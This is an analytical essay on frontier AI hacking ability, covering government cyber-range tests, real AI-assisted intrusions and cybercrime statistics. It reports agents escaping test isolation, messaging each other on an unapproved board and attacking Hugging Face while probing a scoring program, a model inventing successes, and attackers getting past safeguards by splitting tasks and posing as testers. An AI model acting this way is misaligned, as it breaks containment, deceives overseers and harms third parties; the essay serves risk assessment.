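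These results are weaker evidence than a successful attack on a real company would be. The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. The Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once given access, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

### Zero Energy, a network with no planted route

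The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports the Institute's next major result, from a range built to answer that question. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The Institute spent five months on it, with help from the American security company SpecterOps, and planted no route for an attacker. The NCSC reviewed the security design. It found no complete path to the goal, according to Diario TI, which relies on another outlet's summary.

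Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the fullest description of the test network. The network has separate systems of accounts for office work, administration and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, and the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic. Endpoint protection, software that looks for malicious activity on individual machines, runs automatically. The models started on a computer connected to this network, with no login and no internet access.

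The Institute told the models to recover the password hash of the main administrator account for the research section, but gave them no plan for doing so. A hash is a scrambled version of a password, and on Windows an attacker can often log in with the hash alone.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time per success | Median cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
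| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs. A model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of doing that, though GPT-6.2 Astra may still fail sometimes. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

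Many headlines cited GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some contrasted it with the five months people had spent building the range. Thesis9 points out that this compares the time needed to build a test with the time needed to pass it. It doesn't show how long human attackers would have taken.

How the models succeeded may matter more than their speed. The Institute reports that both Astra models formed hypotheses about how the defended services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. This drew on knowledge of network protocols, cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems. The Institute hadn't seen such behaviour in its earlier ranges. If its account is right, defenders can't rely on a model getting stuck when standard techniques fail.

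However, the Institute accidentally made the task easier by misconfiguring a router. This let the models forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network and reach protected servers without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The models still had no passwords, but the Institute says they effectively began as attackers who already had a foothold.

Zero Energy is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can break into a network, but much better evidence of whether it can gain privileges and move through one. Real routers have mistakes in them too, and the Institute's own checks missed this one, but a range with an accidental opening can't show how often a model would get into a network without one. In the next version, the Institute plans to run separate tests starting outside and inside the network.

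### How quickly have models improved?

The Institute has tracked models' cyber skills since 2023. Two years before it tested Mythos Preview, the best available models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete any expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed 73% of them. But each challenge tests a skill in isolation, so a high score doesn't show that a model can sustain a long attack.

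The NCSC's March figures measure longer attacks. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best one eighteen months earlier, which is a doubling about every seven months if growth was steady. The doubling time is hard to interpret because the steps aren't equal units of work. A model that goes from 20 steps to 25 may have improved more than one that goes from 5 to 10, since the later steps are harder. On a range with 32 steps, the maximum score also limits what can be measured. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps in July, which left little room to measure further progress.

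Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The Last Ones takes a person about 20 hours, and the newer Mythos Preview finished it slightly more than half the time. That result is not enough to put the model's cyber time horizon at about 20 hours, because it comes from one range with a single planted route, and the model may be unusually good or bad at this particular attack. A reliable estimate needs many tasks of different lengths, with times from professionals who have done them. Even then, the horizon measures performance under test conditions, and a 20-hour task with no one watching can be much easier than a two-hour task against an alert defender.

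No one can calculate a growth rate from the two company ranges either, because the Institute considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't say by how much. But it can say that it underestimated the pace of progress. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the Institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. Thesis9 reports that the Institute has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year and sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing.

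The jump from no successes to all successes probably exaggerates how much the models changed. Over 32 dependent steps, a model that completes each step 90% of the time finishes about 3% of the time, while one that completes each step 99.9% of the time finishes about 97% of the time. A test that records only whether the model reached the end can therefore make gradual improvement look sudden. But there is other evidence of an unusual jump in 2026. Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol scored far above the earlier trend on an Epoch AI index that combines results on exploit writing and realistic attacks.

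GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy at about 61% lower cost than GPT-6 Astra, and in little more than a third of the time. The median success cost $168 in computing, which would hardly deter a criminal group, although this excludes the cost of getting access to a model without its safeguards.

### Which limits remain?

Zero Energy removed some of the reasons for doubting the April results, but the most important one is still there.

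| Limit of The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| The designers planted a route | Removed |
| The network had weak defences | Largely removed, with some protections still missing |
| Nobody responded to alarms | Remains |
| The attacker started with access to the network | Remains, and the router mistake gave the models more access than intended |
| The network was small and simulated | Remains |

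#### Nobody was watching

Zero Energy's endpoint protection worked automatically, but no person or AI system investigated its alerts or removed the intruder. The range therefore lacked the risk that a wrong move ends the whole attack, which Heelan considers the main difficulty of a real intrusion.

The little evidence on stealth suggests that models are worse at avoiding detection than at other parts of an attack. In March the NCSC found that models' attacks tended to be fairly easy to detect. Irregular tested models on short, separate tasks, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded at all the network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks about evading detection, the two scored about the same, with 52% for GPT-6 Astra and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

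A noisy attack in a cyber range doesn't prove that a model can't attack quietly. In The Last Ones, alarms had no consequences, so the model had no reason to avoid them. In a fair test, the model would be told to avoid detection and would face a competent security team, and the run would end if the team caught it.

Attackers may also not need stealth if they are fast. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that current AI attack tools sacrifice stealth for speed and can go from a foothold to stealing data within minutes. In the same article, Florian Roth, a researcher at the security company Nextron Systems, says that an alert may arrive in seconds while the decision to shut down an important system still takes an hour.

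Strong defences help even if they only slow the attacker down. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours, which would give an attentive security team plenty of time to respond. A company whose security staff go home at night would have much less, because a run that began at six in the evening would end at about half past nine the next morning.

Defenders can also set up honeypots, which are decoy systems that legitimate users have no reason to touch. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre expects current AI attack tools to interact with them. The tools search fast and methodically, so they may well try the decoys along with everything else.

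#### Some protections were off

The Institute had to switch off some Windows security features, including Credential Guard, because they didn't work well inside the simulation. Credential Guard makes it harder to steal login secrets from a computer's memory. Stealing logins is a common way to move through a network, so its absence may have helped the models considerably. The software updates also dated from before September 2026, while the Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, according to Diario TI. The models may therefore have used flaws that later updates had fixed. However, many real companies are at least that far behind on their updates.

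It is therefore unclear how much protection the word "hardened" implies in these tests. The Institute calls Zero Energy a hardened network. Irregular, which tests models on real software and devices, concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Both statements can be true if Irregular's targets had stronger protection, or if finding a way through a network is easier than breaking a single well-made product.

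The difference affects how OpenAI classifies its models. In its safety framework, a model reaches the highest level of cyber risk, "Critical", if it meets either of two criteria. The first is developing working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. The second is devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, from beginning to end, given only a general goal. OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models as Critical, and the Institute says its results support the rating. The results are better evidence that the models meet the second criterion than the first, because Zero Energy was a network built for testing.

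#### A range is not a company

Zero Energy was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now use cloud services for at least some of their logins and security. The range also had no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in a large company. These differences could make a real network either harder or easier to attack, because there is more to search through but there are also more mistakes to find and employees to deceive.

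Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports him saying that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. This is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement, though the NCSC regularly sees how British organisations protect themselves.

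Some direct evidence also comes from outside the ranges. The AI Security Institute describes a configuration mistake in a shared computing system that let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. Exploiting the mistake took five steps, which the Institute's engineers found understandable but not obvious, and which a routine review would probably have missed. A frontier model found the whole chain for under £150 in tokens. The chain was shorter than an attack on a whole company, but nobody had designed it as a puzzle for the model.

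The goal of Zero Energy was also narrow. Recovering an administrator's password hash would usually let an attacker steal files or shut down machines, but the models didn't have to do either. They also didn't have to stay in the network for months, as a spy might want to.

#### The models had no safeguards

The Institute tested the OpenAI models on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards switched off. The public versions refuse or limit help with hacking, so these success rates don't apply to them. The rates are the right ones for judging how dangerous the models would be if someone jailbroke them completely or stole their parameters. A partial jailbreak might give an attacker much less, because the attacker would have to avoid refusals through hours of suspicious activity, and one refusal at a crucial moment could stop the attack as surely as a technical failure.

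Other omissions may instead make the results understate what an attacker could do with these models. The Institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", since better supporting software or a larger budget might let the models do more. It also tested the models without human help, whereas a skilled attacker could take over when a model got stuck, choose the targets and decide when to wait. Zero Energy didn't measure how much an attacker and a model could achieve together.

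A model can fail a cyber range and still be dangerous. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the Zero Energy range, but it was one of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July. Epoch AI reports that the models did this using at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

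## What harm has AI-assisted hacking done so far?

Hackers using language models have broken into hundreds of organisations and stolen millions of records. In most documented cases, they used ordinary commercial models and got in with stolen or weak passwords. It is much harder to tell whether AI has raised the total damage from cybercrime, because the statistics depend on what victims notice and report. In one of the most serious incidents of 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into another company during a test, with no criminals involved.

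### GTG-1002, the first large case

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organisations' networks. The company calls the group GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsors it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

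The attackers told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing the targets' defences. They also built software that split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, such as scanning a machine or checking whether a password worked. Copies of Claude did the tasks, mostly with open-source hacking tools, and people approved the important steps. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving permission. The model then spent two to six hours copying a database and sorting its contents by their value to a spy, which took five to twenty minutes of human work.

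Anthropic estimates, mainly from the speed and volume of the requests, that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. That share is weak evidence of how much the attackers depended on Claude, because hackers automated scanning and password testing decades ago, and a conventional scanner also does most of the work while it runs. Claude added the ability to read the results and choose the next step, which used to require a person. People still picked the targets, built the software and decided what to steal.

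Claude also reported successes that hadn't happened. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Many security experts were unimpressed by Anthropic's announcement. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, points out that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that other organisations could have used to check whether the same group had attacked them. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called the announcement "a marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who didn't believe that the attackers could get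 models to do what nobody else could. According to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), some critics thought Anthropic had made the story up.

The strongest of these objections is that the indicators are missing, since outsiders can't verify the campaign without them. Tentler's doubt looks weaker now, because models have since taken over whole simulated networks without help. That makes this sort of automation plausible, but it doesn't prove that Claude managed it in September 2025.

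Murray also suggests that Claude's fabrications may explain why so few of the attacks succeeded. That is possible, but nobody knows how often human hackers would have succeeded against the same 30 targets. A spy agency that gets into one foreign ministry may consider the campaign a success even if the other 29 attacks fail.

### More victims for each attacker

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a case Amazon investigated that shows more clearly what a model adds. Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably after money, got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. A firewall controls the traffic into an organisation's network, so it is a good place to start an intrusion.

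The attackers scanned the internet for firewalls with an exposed login page, tried commonly reused passwords, and got in where the owner required only a password. They didn't exploit any vulnerability in the firewalls. They then used passwords stored in the firewalls to enter the networks behind them, and at several organisations they copied the entire database of login credentials. They also targeted backup servers, which ransomware gangs often disable before locking a victim's files, though AWS doesn't report that the attackers deployed any ransomware.

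The attackers used at least two commercial AI services to plan the attacks, write the tools and suggest commands. AWS rates the attackers' own skill as low to medium and thinks that, without AI, an operation of this size would have required a much larger and more skilled team. AI helped them reach many more victims, but it didn't enable them to defeat a competent defender. They couldn't fix an exploit that failed or improvise when a network differed from the plan. When they met patched software or closed ports, they moved on to an easier victim. In their own notes, they described one victim's most important systems as "well-protected".

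Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it, also worked faster with AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One of the hackers downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys developers had left in the code. Another broke into a software provider, took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 companies in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of that work. In a separate break-in, the attackers went from one stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

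The hackers took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press the company for a ransom. Anthropic says that the people directing these attacks often didn't understand the systems they were in and left the model to work them out. That probably explains much of the attacks' speed, because learning how an unfamiliar company stores its data used to take time. AI doesn't account for all the damage, though, since ShinyHunters was already carrying out large thefts and most of these intrusions began with stolen credentials.

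A Russian espionage group that Anthropic links to the hackers Midnight Blizzard targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It stole the development software for a drone's vision system, and it took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. The group was already skilled, so the model mostly saved it labour. AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, rewrote and retested it until none did.

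When a security company learns to recognise a hacking tool, the attacker normally has to spend time and money building another. If a model can build the replacement quickly and cheaply, detection sets the attacker back much less. Anthropic says attackers can outpace defenders this way "at least in theory". Defenders can also look for suspicious behaviour that rewriting the software doesn't hide, such as an administrator logging in from an unusual place. In July, Microsoft described the group's method of attacking hotel Wi-Fi guests, which supports part of the case.

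Google has seen Russian-linked hackers use AI to disguise malicious programs by padding them with pointless code. One such program checked the computer's daylight saving time status in 32 places. Another program, PROMPTSPY, ran on Android phones, sent a description of the screen to one of Google's Gemini models and tapped the locations given in the model's response. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its official app store.

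### New vulnerabilities found with ordinary models

In May 2026 Google announced the first zero-day exploit that it believes criminals developed with AI. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the criminals planned to use it on many victims at once. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check after the password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers. An attacker still needed a valid password.

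Google recognised the model's work by the code's long, instructive comments, textbook formatting and invented severity score. These are good clues that a model wrote the exploit, but weaker evidence that a model found the vulnerability, since a person could have found it and asked for the code. Google says it has "high confidence" that AI helped with both.

The type of vulnerability gives Google's view some support. The tool's developer had written an exception into the code based on a mistaken assumption about what to trust. The flaw doesn't cause crashes, so a fuzzer would probably miss it, but a model could notice it by reading the code.

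This well-known case may have had no victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks it may have discovered the attack in time to stop it, and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' mistakes probably hindered the attack.

That spring, a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for political reasons) working alone used Claude to write and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind a large share of the world's websites. The exploit created an administrator account without a valid password and worked on at least four sites. In the largest known theft, which did not need such an exploit, the hacktivist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from a campaign-management service that had left a search function exposed.

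A group in the Chinese city of Changsha, including two undergraduates, had Claude look for vulnerabilities around the clock. The model took apart the software of network devices, wrote exploits for suspected flaws and tested them on copies in a laboratory. Anthropic says this produced more than a dozen "possible" zero-days in one month. Some may not be real, since Claude often invented results for GTG-1002, but the group did confirm several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. The group also targeted about 50 organisations and took personal data from some of them.

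North Korean hackers have used models for more routine work. Google saw the group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check that exploits worked. The model let the group handle more exploits than Google thinks it could practically manage by hand.

The hackers in Anthropic's report used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, the company's less capable models, and none used a Fable or Mythos model. Anthropic partly credits the safeguards on the newer models for this, but the evidence is weak. Fable 5 was on general release for only about two of the nine months the report covers, and hackers who went undetected wouldn't be in it. An order like Lutnick's, which covered only the two most capable models, would have prevented none of the harm in the report.

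A Russian-speaking hacker switched from attacking hotel-booking companies to attacking AI companies, and hit about 30 of them in four days. The hacker's stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, but more than a dozen different attempts to get it failed.

These are all selected cases, and Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones. Its study of 832 banned accounts is broader. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3% of these accounts used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. This figure describes what the users wanted from Claude but doesn't measure how many of them went on to harm anyone.

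### Break-ins by the developers' own agents

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. The company had reduced their safeguards for the test and believed it had isolated them from the outside world. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI realised only on July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

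OpenAI first explained the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test, Epoch AI reported at the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. If METR is right, hiding the answers better might not have prevented the attack.

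METR also found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, although OpenAI thought it had isolated them from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack, which makes the incident hard to dismiss as one agent's odd mistake. But the agents could read each other's messages, so their actions aren't 700 independent pieces of evidence about how the models behave.

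Analysts disagree about what went wrong. Epoch AI emphasises that the models chose to do something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Woodward and Rogoyski object to press stories about models "going rogue", which they think distract from the decisions of the people in charge. In their view, OpenAI told the models to find complex routes through computer systems, turned down the safeguards and failed to contain them. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face, but the models' behaviour still matters because people outside a laboratory usually give agents internet access on purpose.

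Other developers have had the same problem as OpenAI. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Mythos 5, had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In one incident, malicious code from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. A week later Meta said that its AI had also hacked another company, according to a BBC report that Woodward and Rogoyski cite.

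These incidents support a different kind of restriction from the one the government placed on Fable 5. In the Hugging Face case, the developer was using the models itself, with the safeguards deliberately lowered, and one of the models had never been released. Keeping such a model off the market doesn't protect anyone from its developer's tests.

The harm formula for jailbreaks doesn't fit this case either, because no attacker was choosing between tools. Hugging Face would have been harmed just as much if criminals could have downloaded an equally capable model for free. The harm in such cases depends on how often agents attack systems that nobody asked them to attack, and how well the developer contains them. The restrictions that follow apply to the developer's own work. OpenAI accepted one in August, when it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in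 *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Unauthorised attacks by AI agents can also be a reason to restrict sales if the same agents would make such attacks while working for customers. Testers would have to show this by observing the version on sale doing ordinary work with its safeguards on. A cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards is poor evidence of how the agents would behave for customers.

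### Would an effect show up in the statistics?

If AI is making hackers much more productive, overall cybercrime figures should eventually reflect it. People often cite five of these figures, but each also changes for reasons unrelated to AI.

| Figure | Likely effect of AI | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a flaw's disclosure to its first known exploitation | Shorter | Better monitoring, which catches attacks sooner |
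| Vulnerabilities known to be exploited | More | Closer study of attacks, or more published flaws to choose from |
| Reported breaches | More | New reporting laws and late discovery |
| Ransomware payments | Higher | Police action, better backups and victims who refuse to pay |
| Insured losses | Higher | More insurance customers, changes to policies and slow claims |

AI probably explains a large increase in the number of serious vulnerabilities being disclosed and patched, which Epoch AI pointed to in July. But this increase isn't a measure of harm. Epoch AI thinks it comes mainly from defenders, because AI developers were limiting access to the most capable models, and considers the effect on security positive so far.

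The increase also distorts other figures. According to VulnCheck, attackers are known to have exploited about 1.4% of the flaws published in 2026. If defenders used AI to find and publish twice as many flaws and attackers still exploited the same number, the share would fall to 0.7%, which would look like an improvement.

The average time from a flaw's publication to its first exploitation is also hard to interpret. Attackers were exploiting Log4Shell within about a day of its publication in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released, so a short delay is not by itself evidence of AI use. The average for the latest year also tends to be too low, because it leaves out flaws that attackers have yet to exploit. For example, a flaw published in November 2026 and first exploited in 2028 will eventually raise the 2026 average, but it is missing for now. A fairer comparison would use the share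 of each year's new flaws that attackers exploited within, say, 30 days.

Late discovery can hide even a very large effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that hackers break into 100 companies a month until June 2026 and 200 a month from July, and that every victim notices after exactly six months. Newly discovered break-ins would stay at 100 a month through December. The doubling would become visible only in January 2027, and later still in insurance claims. Hackers who steal data for extortion announce themselves quickly, so the delay matters most when counting break-ins by spies.

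Official counts can also rise without any increase in attacks. For example, a new law that raises the share of attacks victims report from 20% to 30% would increase the count by half. Counts also depend on what is treated as a single breach. If attackers steal 200 companies' data from one software provider, one statistician might record one breach and another might record 200. If AI agents made it easier to get from a provider to its customers, the first statistician's count would barely change, but the second's could increase greatly.

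Even when a victim reports an attack, AI's role in it may go undetected. The AI company can see the hacker's instructions, but the victim sees only someone logging in with a real password and running common tools. Google recognised AI's involvement in the zero-day exploit partly from comments in the code, which a more careful criminal would have deleted. Amazon learned so much about the FortiGate attacks because the attackers had left their plans and victims' data on a server that anyone could open. Hackers who use stolen access keys also look like legitimate customers to the AI company, and the French-speaking hacktivist's campaign ran for a month on such keys.

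Total ransomware payments, a common measure of harm, can fall even as attacks increase. The total is the number of victims multiplied by the share who pay and the average payment. If AI raises the number of victims by 20% but the share who pay falls from 40% to 30%, total payments fall by 10%, assuming the average payment stays the same. Victims who refuse to pay can still lose weeks of business, which the payment figures don't include.

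Totals would therefore be weak evidence of how much harm AI has done, whether they rose or stayed flat. A more convincing test would compare the attacks that models help with most to those they hardly affect. If the exploitation of newly patched flaws grew much faster than thefts by dishonest employees, and reporting rules had changed for neither, AI would be a plausible cause. Researchers would still have to rule out other causes, such as better hacking tools that don't use AI.

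### The official warnings

On June 22, 2026, ten days after the order against Fable 5, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published a joint warning that frontier models would transform both attack and defence. They wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." The heads of the UK's NCSC and the cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada and New Zealand signed the warning, along with senior officials from America's NSA and CISA.

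The agencies gave no figures and, CyberScoop notes, cited no secret sources or methods. They probably know of attacks that the public doesn't, so their agreement deserves some weight, but outsiders can't check what it is based on. They were also trying to get company directors to act, which is a reason to expect a firm tone.

They advise organisations to install patches faster, connect fewer systems to the internet, replace unsupported software, require strong login checks and rehearse their response to a break-in. They admit that none of this is new. Two of these measures would have stopped most of the FortiGate attacks, which depended on exposed login pages and weak passwords.

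Woodward and Rogoyski similarly write that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions, and that AI so far makes existing gaps easier to exploit but doesn't create a way into a well-maintained network. The second claim rests on an analysis from November 2025 and is now a little out of date, because the French-speaking hacktivist exploited a flaw that no WordPress update had fixed. But it still describes most known attacks accurately.

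These views are compatible, because the agencies were mostly predicting what would happen and the case reports describe what already has. Part of the prediction has come true. The agencies expected models to exceed what the industry foresaw, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy sooner than the AI Security Institute had predicted. According to CyberScoop, the agencies also expected advanced hacking abilities to become widely available within the year, despite the developers' restrictions. By the autumn, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at writing exploits for Chrome in Anthropic's tests. Attacks by people who first obtained such a model that autumn would hardly appear in the figures for 2026.

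## Are language models more consequential in cybersecurity than in other fields?

Hacking is only one of the dangerous things a language model could help someone do. Developers also test their models for help with biological weapons, for persuasion and for the ability to speed up AI research, yet the US government took Fable 5 offline over cybersecurity. People who think this field is special can mean three different things:

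- Models come closer to human experts in cybersecurity than in other fields.
- Models add more to what an attacker can do, which is the difference s₁ − s₀ in the harm formula.
- The resulting harm is greater, because attacks succeed more often or because each success does more damage.

How skilled a model is, how much it helps attackers, and how much harm that help could cause are separate questions. A model could match the best hackers and still give criminals little help if most of them get in with stolen passwords anyway. It could know much less than a professional virologist and still greatly help someone who has never studied biology. Even a tiny gain for attackers could matter enormously in a field where one success can kill millions of people.

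### Have models caught up with experts elsewhere?

Persuasion is probably the field where models have most clearly overtaken experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by researchers at the AI Security Institute, Oxford and two other universities. The experiments compared how far people and models could change someone's mind in nearly 19,000 text conversations. The strongest human opponents were 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win cash prizes. The debaters shifted people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the models shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

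The models seem to have won by writing more. A debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while a model produced 294 words almost instantly. Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap only slightly. A model's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when it had to write as slowly and briefly as a person.

Models also did well on written biology questions before they became reliable at finding software flaws. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In Heelan's tests, the same model usually missed a known Linux flaw. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says models are improving rapidly in every field the Institute tests and quickly passing expert baselines.

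Experts in AI research were still well ahead of language models, at least in April 2026. Anthropic judged then that Mythos Preview could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but that it was not close to replacing the company's own researchers, especially senior ones. This judgement presumably came from AI researchers, who may see the difficulties of their own job more clearly than those of hacking.

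So cybersecurity isn't the only field in which models are close to expert level. They seem closer to that level in hacking than in AI research, but perhaps not as close as in persuasion, though there is no common scale for comparing a change of opinion with a Linux exploit.

### Why hacking suits language models

The usual explanations for models' skill at hacking are that a computer can check whether an attack worked, attempts take little effort, the work is all digital, models were trained on enormous amounts of code, and long searches can make up for poor judgement. All five are plausible, but they explain models' skill at some parts of hacking much better than at others.

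Automatic checking helps train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* (Brumley, 2026) describes how to build such tasks for hacking. The designer puts a program with at least one confirmed flaw in an isolated environment and gives the model tools. The model submits an input intended to break the program, and it earns a reward if the program crashes when a grader runs it on that input. Brumley prefers this to having another model judge the answers, because models readily generate false claims of success.

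However, if a grader gives every crash the same reward, the model can keep finding the easiest flaw and never learn to look for others. Brumley's grader therefore counts each distinct flaw once, accepts real flaws that the designer didn't know about, and penalizes inputs that do nothing.

Cybersecurity exercises can be checked automatically, whereas a similar exercise in laboratory biology would need someone to grow the cells and measure the result. In persuasion, only the listener can say whether their mind has changed. Models still became more persuasive than experts, so automatic checking can't be essential for outperforming people, even if it makes progress faster and cheaper.

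Checking also helps a model after training, as Heelan's experiment with QuickJS showed. In the hardest scenario, GPT-5.2 had to write a file to disk despite several layers of defences that blocked the standard techniques. After about three hours, it succeeded by chaining seven function calls through the code that runs when a program exits. Heelan had never seen this approach written down. The run cost about $50, or $150 including Heelan's parallel runs. An agent that can test every idea for pennies needs less ingenuity than a person does.

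Larger budgets help with longer attacks too. In the AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models attacked two simulated networks with varying amounts of computing. Their progress rose with the logarithm of the computing used, and the Institute saw no plateau, so each tenfold increase in spending buys roughly the same additional progress. An attacker can therefore use money in place of skill, but the cost of each further step rises steeply. If going from $10 to $100 bought four more steps of an attack, the next four would cost another $900.

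Heelan's distinction between problems that an agent can solve offline and those where a wrong move ends the attempt is useful beyond hacking. Other fields have their own mixture of the two:

| Task | What shows whether an attempt worked | Cost of a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit | A program, within minutes | A little computing |
| Moving through a victim's network | The network's response | Possibly the whole attack, if someone notices |
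| Producing a virus in a laboratory | Measurements, often after days of work | Time and materials |
| Persuading a stranger | What the person later says or does | One listener |
| Testing an idea in AI research | An experiment, which may take hours or weeks | Computing, sometimes a great deal |

Patient search works best when a computer can test each attempt at low cost. A hacker's agent can follow a thousand bad leads and lose only a few thousand dollars, while an AI researcher with a thousand bad ideas can't test them all in large training runs. But some AI research is also easy to test. If the task is to make a piece of code run faster, a computer can time the result. There is no such test for choosing which question to study or which company to rob.

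The amount of code in the training data probably matters too. The NCSC found that models did much worse at reverse engineering, for which they had little training data. But models were also trained on a great deal of biology, which didn't make them equally useful in a laboratory.

### Did developers simply train for it?

One objection is that models do well in cybersecurity because developers put more effort into it, not because the field is naturally easier for them. According to an AI-generated abstract of *Thoughts on Claude Mythos*, Millidge (2026) attributes Mythos's jump in hacking ability mainly to targeted reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and less to the model's greater size. Brumley, who works for the security company Bugcrowd, says he has supplied some companies with up to 10,000 training environments a month. He has an interest in such environments being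 seen as important, but the number suggests that somebody is training models heavily for this work. OpenAI openly trained GPT-6 Cyber for security.

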